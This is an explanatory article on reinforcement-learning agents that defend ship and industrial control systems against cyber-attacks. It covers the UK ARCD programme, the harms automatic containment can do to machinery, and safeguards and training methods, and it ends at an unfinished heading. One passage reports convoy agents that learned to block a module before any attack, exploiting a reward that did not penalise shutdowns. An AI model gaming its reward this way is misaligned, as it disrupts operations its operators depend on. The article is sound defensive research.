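# Automated cyber defence of ship and industrial control systems, and how operators oversee it

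## Ship control systems, cyber incidents and the people on watch

Automated cyber defence uses software to choose, and sometimes carry out, the response to a cyber-attack. Using software to choose the response is newer than using it to detect intrusions. Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, found that most work on AI for cyber defence had gone into detecting intrusions so that a person could decide how to respond.

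On ships, in industrial plants and in vehicles, the response to a cyber incident acts on operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical machinery. A defensive agent is the software that chooses the response, and a wrong choice can harm the equipment, for example by stopping a pump or an engine. The operator, the person on watch who runs the machinery, is usually an engineer or a driver with no training in cyber security, and may be unable to tell a good response from a bad one.

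### From the sensor to the console

On a large ship, the main OT system is the integrated platform management system (IPMS), which the crew uses to monitor and run propulsion, power, cooling and damage control. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Operational Technology Cyber Security* (Wilson, Menzies and colleagues, 2024) describes a generic, deliberately simplified IPMS based on open sources.

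In a ship's control system, a sensor in the chilled water plant, which keeps electronics and compartments cool, measures the water temperature. The signal goes to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that directly controls a machine. The PLC repeatedly compares the temperature with a set value and speeds up a pump or opens a valve as needed, without human help. Remote terminal units gather readings from equipment and pass commands back to it. Network switches connect these devices to a backbone of two rings, so if a cable fails on one ring, there is still a path round the other. Engineers use consoles to see the temperature, acknowledge alarms and enter a new set value, which travels back down the same route. There are also local operating panels beside the machinery.

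The two rings are there for reliability, but the layout also affects security. In the version Wilson and colleagues simulate, every console, remote terminal unit or panel attached to a switch can reach every other one, so an intruder on one console can reach any other device in a single step.

An IPMS also raises alarms, mostly for failures and odd readings that have nothing to do with attacks. A high temperature looks the same on the screen whether a pump has worn out or somebody has tampered with the set value. Wilson and colleagues assume that a separate security tool checks the ship's alarms for signs of an intruder.

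The IPMS follows the standard design for industrial control systems, so a power station or a waterworks has much the same parts in the same order. In a waterworks, the sensor might measure the level in a tank, the PLC runs the pump that fills it, and the operator sits in a control room. BMT, the engineering consultancy that led the ship study, states on its product page, BMT's *IPMSRL*, that its approach adapts to offshore wind, energy and ports, but this is a supplier's description of its own product, and the page names no installation ashore. The shared design is a good reason to expect the methods to carry over, but a much weaker reason to expect the same consequences, because the effect of a PLC stopping depends on the machine attached to it.

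### How OT differs from office computing

Wilson and colleagues call operational technology (OT) "brittle" because of its old equipment, its design assumptions and its lack of modern security controls. Owners rarely install the security protections common on office systems, and these leave some threats uncovered even where they are installed.

In *Towards autonomous cyber-defence*, a paper for the 2024 CAMLIS conference on machine learning in security, Cheah, Stone and colleagues studied military vehicles built to a NATO standard. The engine, navigation, media and other modules exchange messages over a shared channel by writing to topics that other modules read. By default, the specification does not require a module to prove its identity, so an attacker who takes over the media module can write false positions to the GPS topic, and the navigation module will read them.

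Cheah and colleagues add several difficulties that office networks mostly do not have. OT is varied, and often opaque to outsiders because it is bespoke, proprietary or confidential. Outside connections are intermittent, so defences cannot rely on the central servers and guaranteed links that commercial response tools depend on. They also describe what they call the rare signals problem. An emergency brake signal is always a statistical anomaly but is usually genuine, so a filter that discards anomalies would discard it too.

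Blocked messages in a control system can have physical consequences. MITRE, the US non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attack methods, explains that if an attacker blocks a command, the equipment may be unable to correct an unsafe condition, and that blocking a report hides the equipment's current state. A defender who cuts off a suspect device can stop the same messages. Cheah and colleagues give the example of a security filter that discards engine control messages. When an office laptop is isolated, somebody loses an afternoon's work, but isolating a controller can remove what was keeping a machine within its limits.

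### Containment, eradication and recovery

Most descriptions of incident response use terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), particularly its Special Publication 800-61. When Wilson and colleagues built their simulator, the current edition was the 2012 *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*. It sets out three kinds of action for a team to take once it has established that an attack is under way.

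Containment keeps the incident from spreading or doing more damage. The team might shut down a system, disconnect it from the network or disable certain functions. During eradication, the team deletes malware, disables stolen accounts and fixes the weaknesses the attacker used to get in. During recovery, administrators return systems to normal operation, perhaps by restoring clean backups, and confirm that they work.

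Wilson and colleagues turn these into actions that a defensive agent can take on a device in the ship's network. Containing a device puts it out of operation and stops the infection spreading from it. Eradicating cleans the device, and recovering returns it to service. The agent can also wait. Containment here is a little harsher than in NIST's version, which includes partial measures, because the crew always lose the use of the device. A console that the agent has contained and cleaned stays out of operation until the agent recovers it.

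NIST warns that containing an infected computer by disconnecting it can cause damage, and the warning applies well beyond offices. Some malicious programs regularly contact another machine, and if disconnection makes that contact fail, they may overwrite or encrypt everything on the infected computer's disk.

Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) replaced the 2012 guide in April 2025 with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*. They recall that in 2012 a team could usually finish with an incident in a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months. They keep the three terms but drop the step-by-step instructions because, they say, the details vary too much between technologies and go out of date too quickly. They suggest letting security products perform some containment automatically, such as quarantining malware or moving a compromised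 computer to an isolated network. They also recommend that human handlers remain able to choose and perform containment by hand, "instead of or in addition to" the automatic kind. Before recovery starts, they want the organisation to consider how much recovery itself will disrupt operations.

### The stages of an attack

A defender also needs a way to describe how far an attack has progressed. MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue has a separate version for industrial control systems. MITRE divides this version into twelve stages, called tactics, and each tactic is something the attacker wants to achieve.

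| Stage | What the attacker is trying to do |
|---|---|
| Initial Access | Get into the control system |
| Execution | Run malicious code or commands |
| Persistence | Keep a foothold through restarts and repairs |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher permissions |
| Evasion | Avoid detection |
| Discovery | Learn what is on the network |
| Lateral Movement | Move from one device to others |
| Collection | Gather data about the plant |
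| Command and Control | Communicate with the devices already taken |
| Inhibit Response Function | Stop safety systems and operators from responding |
| Impair Process Control | Manipulate or disable the physical process |
| Impact | Disrupt or destroy the systems and their surroundings |

The first nine stages would be familiar to anyone who defends an office network. The industrial version exists because attackers on a plant can have other goals. *MITRE Releases ATT&CK for ICS as Common Lexicon for Industrial Cyber Defense*, from the water industry's security information-sharing body WaterISAC, lists these as disrupting a process, destroying property and injuring or killing people. Inhibit Response Function is the least intuitive of the added stages. Protective functions lie dormant until something goes wrong, so an attacker can alter them while everything on the operator's screen still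 appears fine, as the US cyber security agency CISA explains in *Inhibit Response Function (TA0107)*.

Wilson and colleagues use the stages as a scale. In their simulator, an infection on a device has some probability of advancing at each step, and it takes more to deal with at later stages. This is convenient for training, but an actual intruder may skip stages or go back to earlier ones. The catalogue also keeps changing. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes the April 2026 release, which added a finer layer of sub-techniques to the industrial version and separate entries for blocking a command and blocking a report.

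### How a defensive agent learns

Most agents in this field learn through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The agent acts in a simulated environment and receives points or penalties for the results. It gradually adjusts its policy, the learned rule that maps observations to actions, to earn a higher total.

Suppose an attacker has infected a console that is next to a healthy PLC on the network. The agent can wait or isolate the console. Isolating it carries a penalty of 1 point, because the engineer loses a screen. If the agent waits, there is a 30 per cent chance that the infection reaches the PLC, which carries a penalty of 10 points. The agent is not given these figures, but tries both actions thousands of times and records the results. The average for waiting settles near −3 (0.3 × −10), while isolating always gives −1, so the policy becomes "isolate". Now suppose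 that this console is the only one from which the crew can start the fire pumps, and the designers raise the penalty for isolating it to 5 points. The same training now produces "wait", even though the attack is the same.

Real tasks run over many steps, so the agent has to judge an action by its later effects too. The agents of Cheah and colleagues estimate Q(s, a), the total future score expected after taking action a in situation s, with later points counting for less than earlier ones. They then take the action with the highest Q. The points in that study came from the convoy's mission. A truck earned 5 points for arriving on time with its cargo, 4 for arriving late with its cargo, 2 for arriving without its cargo, and none if it never arrived.

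Because that scheme did not separately penalise switching equipment off, one of the first behaviours the agents learned was to block a module at the very start, before any attack had begun. This prevented the attack from working. Cheah and colleagues regarded this as a valid but static policy, and they changed the training data and what the agents could observe to encourage more responsive behaviour. They also planned to add a reward for keeping systems available.

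According to Cheah and colleagues, rule-based methods have rigorous foundations and inspire high confidence, but they adapt badly to new attacks and require somebody to model the system in detail first, which is hard with old or proprietary equipment. Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) makes a similar case against the scripted "playbooks" in commercial products, and adds that methods that learn from large datasets struggle with such a diverse problem. Frazer-Nash is an engineering consultancy that managed much of the research, so it is hardly neutral. However, Lohn and colleagues, at two policy research centres, also called reinforcement learning the leading approach. They found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use as of June 2023.

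### Who is on watch

The 2012 NIST guide assumes a staffed organisation. It calls for a team of "highly experienced and proficient staff members" to interpret the evidence, and warns of costly mistakes without one. If the responsible person does not answer, the guide has the caller wait perhaps 15 minutes and then try the team's manager.

Wilson and colleagues argue for building defensive agents partly because there "may be a lack of trained cyber personnel" on deployed vessels. Writing about OT in general, Cheah and colleagues say the first line of defence is usually an operator with no cyber security expertise, such as the driver of a vehicle, whose attention is elsewhere and who may already be overloaded. They expect such a person to interact with the defences in ways the designers did not foresee.

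It is hard to imagine the driver in their own scenario working out the right response on the road. A convoy carries cargo between two bases, with a person driving the lead truck and the others following automatically. An insider at the rear base has hijacked a module in the lead truck, and the module begins to send false GPS positions. The truck's estimate of its own location drifts away from the truth, and the convoy heads for a destination the attacker has chosen, going further off course every minute until the attack is detected. To fix this, someone must first cut off the false messages and then reset the navigation module, because false messages that are still arriving after a reset can corrupt it again. The reset is necessary because the module has a noise filter that rejects positions far from its current estimate, so once the estimate is corrupt, the filter rejects the correct positions.

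In simulation, one agent isolated the module and another reset the navigation. They earned the full score except in one variation, where the attack came from the first of two GPS modules and the isolating agent cut off a distance sensor instead. The attacker followed a script and the alerts were written into the scenario, so the result shows that agents can learn the sequence but gives little indication of how often they would get it right on a real truck. The driver would have been best placed to notice that the wrong device had been cut off, but the software was making ten decisions a second.

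QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* (2025) also describes an industry-wide shortage of human cyber operators, and Frazer-Nash says the Ministry of Defence cannot expand its human defences fast enough. Neither company gives a figure, and both were under contract to work on automated defence. The argument for automation on ships and vehicles does not really depend on a shortage, though, because even a navy with plenty of specialists would be unlikely to put one on every watch of every ship, and no army will put one in every truck.

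### The Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme

The ship study, the convoy study and much of the other published work on defensive agents for military OT have links to the same British programme, Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD). The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research agency, funded the programme. According to Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter*, it ran for four years and ended in March 2025. Frazer-Nash elsewhere gives the dates as March 2022 to March 2025, which fits its three-year contract within the longer programme.

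The work had two tracks, according to QinetiQ's *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*. In the first, Frazer-Nash provided the agents. In the second, QinetiQ, a defence technology company, and its partner QTSL built test environments and evaluated the agents. Frazer-Nash mostly commissioned work from others, awarding more than 100 tasks to small firms, universities and large contractors. It spent more than £20 million on research, or roughly £200,000 a task, and many tasks lasted only five or six months. ARCD is therefore best thought of as a large collection of small studies, a few of which progressed to physical equipment. One team put its agents on Dstl's stand-in for a Royal Navy platform management system. Another tried a "cyber first aid" agent, designed to help non-specialists, on a drone system.

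Dstl wanted military platforms that defend and repair themselves, an ambition described in the newsletter as "aspiring to achieve 'Full Auto' Cyber Defence". The programme's more modest formal goals were to build a concept demonstrator that could respond to attacks on its own in a military setting, improve the skills of British suppliers, and learn where machine learning does and does not help. By the final year, Frazer-Nash was reporting that several of the concepts were ready to support human defenders, which was still some way short of full automation.

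The publicly announced follow-on keeps to that more limited use. In July 2025 Dstl gave Frazer-Nash a two-year contract called Autonomous Defensive Cyber. Frazer-Nash's *New contract award to extend UK Defence Cyber research* (2025) describes the contract's subject as cyber situational awareness, a picture of what is happening on the networks, for human users or future teams of humans and AI. The company also promises to turn ARCD's concepts into operational capability. Work on the ship system continued to appear in public. Frazer-Nash's *AMLUCS 2025 agenda* (2025), for a conference that September, lists a talk by Alec Wilson of BMT on deploying autonomous defence onto a physical system of military relevance.

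Two broader British plans followed in 2026. The Ministry of Defence invited companies to an industry day on 17 July for its new *Programme Frontier*, which begins with AI tools to reduce the ministry's own cyber risk. The ministry wants products that can be developed into working tools on its networks within months. Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* reports that GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, intends to have software agents identifying and responding to threats against critical national infrastructure at machine speed within five years.

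## How automatic containment can harm the machinery it protects

A defensive agent learns to avoid harmful responses only if the simulator penalises them. The convoy agents, for example, blocked a module before any attack had begun. Designers therefore need to know how each response affects the machinery before they train an agent.

### Tracing a response to the machinery

Engineers can work out one device at a time whether containment would harm the machinery. They list the signals that enter and leave the device, and find out what each receiver does when its signal stops. They then estimate how long the machinery can run in that state before it reaches a limit, and whether somebody could take over by hand in that time.

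The list has to come from the actual wiring, because one small part can serve a lot of equipment. A 1988 report in the files of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes a failed fuse at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. The fuse protected a circuit of twelve instruments, including four controllers for the systems that feed water to the reactor, and when it failed, the feed pumps tripped. The cause was an electrical fault, but a security response that cut power to that circuit would have tripped the same pumps.

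If the process changes at a steady rate, the time available is the distance to the limit divided by the rate. Suppose a ship's chilled water is at 7°C, the electronics it cools can tolerate water at up to 15°C, and the water warms by 0.5°C a minute when the pump stops. The crew then have (15 − 7) ÷ 0.5 = 16 minutes. An automated response could stop the pump for two minutes, but not for half an hour unless somebody can start it by hand. These figures are invented, and a ship's engineers would supply the real ones.

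Process industries already have a method for such questions, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through a plant asking what would happen if, for example, a flow stopped or ran backwards. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), a survey of 330 professionals for the training company SANS, found that only 23 per cent included cyber risks to OT in a HAZOP or similar study.

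Cheah and colleagues used a different aid for their convoy, a tree diagram that lists possible defences against each step of an attack. They used the tree to choose the agents' actions and did no calculations on it. Such a tree helps find responses, but somebody still has to work out how each one would affect the vehicle.

### Five responses on a chilled water plant

The table applies the method to a chilled water plant in which a PLC controls a pump using a temperature sensor wired directly to the PLC. Its entries are based on common settings, and a real installation may behave differently.

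| Response | What the crew lose | What the pump does | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock an account | Commands made under that login, on every console | Keeps running to the last set value | An administrator unlocks the account |
| Isolate a console | One screen, with its alarms and controls | Keeps running to the last set value | Clean the console if necessary and reconnect it |
| Block traffic to the PLC | Remote readings and commands for this plant | Keeps running, unless the PLC needs data from elsewhere | Remove the block and check the set value |
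| Restart the PLC | Readings, commands and automatic control until it is back | Usually stops | Nothing reverses it; the crew may have to start the pump again |
| Shut a network segment | Remote readings and commands for every machine on it | Depends on each machine's settings | Reopen the segment and check each machine |

Locking an account affects the machinery less than the other containment actions do, but its effect on the crew depends on who or what uses the account. If the whole watch shares one login, locking it prevents them all from entering commands at any console. If the account belongs to the program that copies readings to the consoles, the displays stop updating. When the ship is at sea, the only person able to unlock the account may be ashore.

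Isolating a console does little harm while the PLC is in automatic control. It does more harm if an engineer has switched the pump to manual control and is adjusting its speed from that console. The pump then stays at the last speed set, even if the temperature changes, until the engineer reaches another console or the local panel.

When a filter blocks traffic to the PLC, the console may go on showing the last temperature it received. An old reading of 7°C makes the plant look healthy unless the display marks it as out of date. The PLC may also rely on a value from another device, such as the sea water temperature. If that value stops arriving, the PLC may keep using the last one, switch to a default or stop the pump, depending on a setting. An engineer may have chosen that setting many years ago, so the agent's designers have to look it up. A filter can also block only commands, so that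 the crew can watch the plant but not adjust it, or only reports, so that they can adjust it but not watch it.

A restart is harder on the machinery because a PLC usually switches its outputs off while it restarts. The pump stops, and a spring may push a valve fully open or shut, depending on its design. After the restart, the PLC may use the set value stored in its program instead of the one the crew last entered.

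Shutting off a network segment disrupts several machines at once and can break links between them. For example, a generator's controller may need load readings from elsewhere before it allows a large pump to start. When the segment reopens, the devices all reconnect at once, and the crew may face a burst of alarms.

Stopping the bad messages does not always return a device to normal either. The convoy truck's navigation module still needed a reset afterwards, whereas a simpler version that Cheah and colleagues modelled without the noise filter corrected itself. An entry in the "how to undo it" column therefore depends on what data the device retains, as well as on what the agent did to it.

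### Failures that speed makes worse

A person who isolates the wrong device will usually notice a problem before isolating another, but software may act again before any effect is visible. The convoy agents made ten decisions a second. At that rate, an agent would make 1,200 decisions during a two-minute PLC restart, most of them before the temperature had visibly changed.

Emergency signals are easy to mistake for attacks because they are rare. A real fire may look like an attack to detection software because sensors fail and pumps start in combinations that never occur on an ordinary day. In an earlier convoy scenario, Cheah and colleagues had the attacker send a false fire alarm to delay the trucks. The possible defences included cutting off the sender, switching off the source of the alarm, blocking that one alarm and blocking all alarms. Blocking all alarms would stop the false one but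 leave the crew with no warning of a real fire. A driver can check for smoke in a few seconds, but the agent will have acted by then.

A filter that drops safety messages can hide an emergency or cause a shutdown, depending on how engineers designed the signal. Some devices send a message only in an emergency. Others send a signal continuously, and the machine stops if the signal disappears. It is safer to give these signals their own wiring, or at least a route that bypasses the filter.

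Several isolations that are each reasonable can together cause a serious loss. A ship with two chilled water pumps can spare either one, so an agent that considers each pump separately may isolate both. The risk is greater when several agents act at the same time. Partly for this reason, Cheah and colleagues put a coordinating agent above the others rather than letting them negotiate as equals. If they had negotiated, each agent would have learned what the others were doing one time step late, and might already have taken a bad action. A coordinating agent helps within one group of agents, but something still has to track what is out of service across the whole ship.

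Duplicated equipment can also fail together when it shares a network, as happened at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in August 2006. *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Krebs, 2008) reports that a flood of traffic on the plant's internal network locked up the controllers of two water pumps. The security news site OODA Loop, quoting a regulator's notice, adds that a PLC system with a built-in duplicate failed at the same moment and the operators had to shut the reactor down by hand. An agent that shuts off a network segment may likewise disable both a device and its backup.

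Repeated restarts are a problem even where one restart is harmless. In the chilled water plant example, a restart stops the pump for two minutes and warms the water by 1°C. If the plant removes 0.1°C a minute once running, it needs ten minutes to recover from each restart. If the agent restarts the PLC every four minutes because the alert keeps coming back, the water warms by a net 0.8°C each time. It passes 15°C during the tenth restart, about 38 minutes after the first one began. An agent that evaluates only the next two minutes would accept every restart.

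Finally, if the agent stops a machine whenever it detects signs of an attack, an intruder can stop the machine by faking those signs. This may take less access than reaching the machine's controller. More sensitive detection makes this tactic easier, as does a faster response, which leaves nobody time to check whether the evidence looks staged.

### Shutdowns and updates that stopped operations

Automatic response is still uncommon in plants. Christopher found that 12 per cent of respondents had introduced or significantly expanded OT-specific response automation in the previous year, the lowest share for any technology in the survey. The documented failures therefore come from ordinary software and conventional safety systems, and none of those described here involved a learned agent. They are evidence of how machinery reacts when data disappears or security software fails, but they give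 little indication of how often an agent would make such a mistake.

On 7 March 2008, Unit 2 at Hatch shut down automatically from full power. According to Krebs, an engineer had installed an update on a computer in the plant's business network, which collected chemical and diagnostic data from a control system. The update synchronised data between the computer and the control system. The engineer did not know that rebooting the computer would also reset the data on the control system. Technicians knew that the networks could communicate in both directions but had not yet dealt with it. The shutdown lasted 48 hours. A consultant quoted by Krebs put the price of replacement power in such cases at about $1 million a day.

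Krebs writes that the safety systems mistook the missing data for a drop in cooling water. The plant's own notice from that day, in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008), records an actual drop. The reactor lost its feedwater and shut down when the water level reached 3 inches above the instruments' zero mark. The level kept falling to about 60 inches below zero, while the top of the fuel was about 150 inches below zero. The plant was still investigating the cause when it filed the notice. One inference that would mostly reconcile the two accounts is that the missing data upset the feedwater controls and the level then fell. Under either explanation, the reboot of an office computer led to the reactor shutdown.

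On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to the detection data in CrowdStrike's security software, which watches computers for signs of attack, made Windows machines crash. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected, and airlines, hospitals and broadcasters had to suspend services. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the machines that had already crashed kept crashing on starting, before they could download the correction. Technicians had to repair them one at a time, often in person. Most of the affected machines were office and service computers, not controllers, but the consoles of many industrial systems also run Windows.

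### Safeguards outside the agent

The most important safeguard is a safety system that the agent can neither command nor block, with its own sensors and its own means of making the machine safe. At Hatch, two backup systems started automatically when the water level fell to 35 inches below zero, and restored it. Designers can also keep the agent away from such equipment with an action mask, which removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses, but separate wiring protects better than a software rule.

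Krebs also recounts a 1999 pipeline rupture near Bellingham, Washington, that killed three young people. A computer failure just beforehand had locked out the central control room, so technicians could not relieve the pressure. Protection that acts at the pipeline itself does not depend on a working control room.

Many safety systems protect a machine by stopping it, which may be dangerous on a ship. *CERP*, a procedure proposed for ships' crews by Erstad, Hopcraft and colleagues, gives the example of ransomware that takes away control of steering and propulsion. The crew can begin the cyber response straight away in open sea with no immediate danger, but in a busy traffic lane they must first take manual control, get clear and warn nearby ships. An agent that receives only data about the network cannot distinguish these situations, so its designers would have to give it data on the ship's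 position and nearby traffic, or leave the timing of the response to the crew.

Local manual control lets somebody run a machine from beside it. Operators at Hatch needed manual control even though the plant's safety systems worked. The flow from one backup system began to oscillate, and the oscillation stopped after they switched that system to manual. Manual control is a real fallback only if it bypasses whatever the agent might contain. In the simulated ship that Wilson and colleagues built, the local panels are attached to the same network switches as the consoles, so an agent could isolate the panels too. A panel that works through the PLC also can't be used while the PLC restarts. A hand-operated valve or a starter wired directly to the motor avoids both problems.

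Designers can prevent excessive restarts by limiting the number of actions per hour, based on what the machinery can tolerate. On the chilled water plant, a two-minute stop and ten minutes of recovery take twelve minutes, so the plant can sustain at most five restarts an hour. A large motor may need a lower limit, because each start heats its windings. Designers also need to limit how much of a group can be out of service at once, because one permitted action on each of two pumps still leaves the ship with no working pump.

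If an agent can take only a limited number of automatic actions in a given period, an attacker could use up the allowance with false alarms and then begin the real attack. An agent that reaches its limit would do better to alert the operator and keep recommending actions, without carrying them out, than to stop responding. The choice between acting automatically and asking for approval depends on more than the number of recent actions, but a limit sets at least one clear point for switching to approval.

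Automatic reversal puts a time limit on containment. For example, the agent might block traffic to a PLC for ten minutes unless the operator extends the block. This protects the crew from a block that nobody remembers or knows how to remove. Automatic reversal suits account locks and traffic filters, but it cannot undo a restart. The timer also has to run somewhere that the containment does not cut off. Otherwise the command to lift the block may not arrive, just as machines hit by the CrowdStrike update could not receive the correction. If the attacker is still present when the block ends, the attack resumes, so the agent should first check whether the suspicious messages are still arriving at the filter.

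Whichever safeguards a ship or plant uses, its engineers need a record of what the agent did and when. Otherwise they may spend hours looking for a mechanical fault in a pump that the agent stopped. Lee (2026) warns in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* that many industrial organisations already cannot determine what caused a failure, and that autonomous decisions will make this harder. Lee runs Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial networks, so he has a commercial interest in this warning. He also advises organisations to keep the ability to operate without AI, a recommendation in which he has little commercial interest.

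### How long operators can run a plant by hand

Manual control is the fallback for most of these failures, but the best available figures suggest that many sites could not rely on it for long. In its 2026 survey, SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could maintain safe production by hand, without central control, for more than 48 hours (reported in Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*). Only 15 per cent said they were fully capable, while 34 per cent said partially and 40 per cent did not know.

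The 40 per cent may be the more worrying figure, since it suggests many sites have never tried. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) also reports that 16 per cent of respondents had never formally tested their plans for staying in operation or recovering, while 29 per cent tested them at least once a year. All of these figures are respondents' own assessments, not measured results. Seven security vendors sponsored the survey, and several of them sell tools for monitoring industrial networks.

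Security executives were much more confident. All who answered a separate SANS survey expected production to continue if attackers fully compromised the company's office network. Sixty-two per cent expected to run on manual controls for a time, and the rest expected to run indefinitely on isolated control systems. The comparison is not exact, because the two surveys asked different questions and SANS did not say how many executives replied. But Zorz also reports that only 58 per cent of the executives' incident exercises required attendance by plant managers and frontline operators, who would have to run the plant by hand.

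In 2023, the SANS Institute found that 56 per cent of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity during a cyber incident. A site can have and practise such a plan without being able to keep up safe production for two days, so this more reassuring older figure does not mean that the ability has since fallen sharply.

Two days may not be enough. Hinton reports that 31 per cent of ransomware incidents in the 2026 survey put a facility or system out of action for between eight and 30 days, and another 11 per cent for one to three months. The response can also depend on what a few people know, as 68 per cent of respondents said losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at severe risk. An agent can isolate a controller within a second, and the crew may then have to work manually for weeks.

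The 15 per cent figure has since reached policymakers. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026, makes 18 recommendations to the US government, covering AI-enabled defences for OT and the ability to keep operating through disruption. The website The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, notes that the coalition cites the figure. It also quotes a sceptical response from John Strand, a security firm owner, who agrees with the advice but says that some old systems cannot be isolated from the network without serious operational problems. Containment may not be an option for such equipment, however well the agent chooses when to use it.

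The SANS surveys cover industrial sites, and a ship's crew may be better or worse prepared. Crews practise for emergencies, and the offshore operator that Erstad and colleagues worked with held drills every three months. But Erstad and colleagues also found that seafarers have little or no formal education in cyber risk and mostly improvise. A crew may be able to steer by hand without realising that the defensive agent made it necessary.

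## Training a defensive agent on a simulated ship control system

IPMSRL, BMT's simulator of a ship's IPMS, penalises an agent for some of the harms that containment can do, such as leaving a healthy console out of service. The agent loses more points if it lets an infection reach a controller. The simulator does not model the machinery, so it cannot show equipment warming up when a pump stops. BMT presented two studies of agents trained on IPMSRL, in October 2023 and October 2024, and has since moved some agents onto Dstl's stand-in for a Royal Navy system.

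### The simulated ship

IPMSRL models the ship's network as linked nodes. The critical nodes represent the chilled water plants and the propulsion system. The other nodes are consoles, local panels, remote terminal units, PLCs and network switches, which an attacker can infect on the way to the critical nodes.

Each episode starts with an infection on one of these devices. At every step, the infection may advance through MITRE's twelve stages or spread to a neighbouring device. Infected devices act independently, so three infected devices give the attacker three chances per step, while each defensive agent still gets one action. An attack that has spread is therefore very hard to reverse. Researchers can also set how much the attacker knows, from a fully targeted attacker that moves directly towards the critical nodes to a fully viral one that moves to any neighbour at random.

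A device may raise an alert when the attacker tries to infect it or when it is already infected. The alert gives the stage of the infection at that moment and does not update. If it shows stage 2 and the infection advances to stage 7, the agent still sees stage 2 until another alert arrives or the agent acts on the device. Acting on a device reveals its true state, but only to the agent that acted.

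The agent can contain, eradicate, recover or wait. On critical nodes it can only recover or wait, so it cannot shut down propulsion as a precaution. Each action takes effect after a delay that depends on the action and on how far the infection has progressed. Wilson and colleagues meant the delays to reflect the difference between changing a password early in an infection and quarantining a whole system later.

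An episode lasts at most 50 steps. The defenders win and score 1 if, at some point before the end, no device is infected or still contained. They lose and score −1 if any critical node becomes infected. Any other outcome is a draw and scores 0. An agent therefore cannot win by containing every device and leaving them all contained.

When Wilson and colleagues suppressed every alert, however, the defenders drew nearly all their episodes, probably because they contained devices blindly and never found out when it was safe to restore them. A crew might regard losing its consoles for the whole incident as a defeat rather than a draw.

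A step in IPMSRL has no fixed length in seconds, so nobody can compare an agent's response time with the minutes available at a chilled water plant. An earlier simulator, described by Silva, Hickert and colleagues in *AlphaSOC* (2022), allows this comparison because each step lasts one second. It models the steering and propulsion of a large ship with two rudders, including the physics of its movement. The attacker cuts off a device's communications, which may make the ship drift from its heading or speed. The defender sees that drift, along with alerts that are sometimes false or missing. It can investigate a device, which keeps the defender busy for a short time, or reset the device to a safe state under a new network address, which takes the device offline briefly. The trained agent mostly chose to investigate, and on average it found and dealt with attacks within 25 seconds. However,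 Silva and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not falsify the sensor readings, so their agent could always rely on the ship's reported heading.

### How PPO trains the agents

Both BMT studies use Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method that trains two neural networks together. The actor, which is the policy, gives each possible action a probability based on what the agent observes. The critic estimates how much reward the agent can expect from the current situation onwards.

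After a batch of episodes, the training program compares the rewards that followed each action with the critic's estimate. Suppose the critic's estimate was 0.5, and the agent contained a console and earned 0.9 over the rest of the episode. The difference, +0.4, is called the advantage, and the program makes the agent more likely to contain the console in similar situations. If the agent had earned only 0.3, the advantage would have been −0.2 and the program would have made the action less likely.

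A single lucky episode could push the policy too far, so PPO limits each update. Let A be the advantage and ρ the action's new probability divided by its old one. PPO adjusts the actor to increase

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where "clip" holds ρ within the stated range. BMT's second study set ε to 0.2. If the old policy contained the console 20 per cent of the time, the update gains nothing by raising that above 24 per cent. Larger changes have to build up over many batches, and a full training run of 2.5 million steps had about 500 of them. Later rewards counted for slightly less than immediate ones, by a factor of 0.995 per step, so a reward 50 steps away still kept about 78 per cent of its value.

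The first study trained two agents at once, which makes it harder to credit the right action for a result. If one agent cleans a console while the other waits, the waiting agent's critic may credit the waiting. Wilson and colleagues compared agents with separate critics to agents that shared one critic but kept separate actors. With the shared critic, the agents were winning almost every episode after 800,000 steps. With separate critics, their average outcome was 0.966 after a million steps, and their training runs varied more. Earlier research on other tasks had found that sharing a critic made performance worse, so the result may not carry over to other simulators. The critic is needed only for training, and on a ship each agent would use its own actor to choose actions.

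According to the Frazer-Nash newsletter, the two agents took on separate roles, such as "container" and "eradicator", without being told to, and did better than a single agent.

Wilson and colleagues then varied the share of alerts that reached the defenders. The study had no false alerts. The outcome average in the table counts a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

| Alerts that get through | Average outcome | Possible win rate | Average steps |
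|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.9995 | 99.9–99.95% | 3.3 |
| 90% | 0.996 | 99.2–99.6% | 3.9 |
| 75% | 0.977 | 95.4–97.7% | 5.8 |
| 50% | 0.791 | 58.3–79.1% | 23.0 |
| 25% | 0.546 | 9.3–54.6% | 43.5 |

The win rates are ranges because a draw counts as half a win. At 75 per cent of alerts, an average score of 0.977 means a win rate of 97.7 per cent if every other episode was a loss. If every other episode was a draw, the win rate w satisfies w + (1 − w)/2 = 0.977, so w is 95.4 per cent. The paper's summary gives a win rate of over 97.5 per cent, which is right only if the agents almost never drew. The lower win rate would be better for the ship, because it would mean that the defenders never lost a critical system.

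### What the reward teaches

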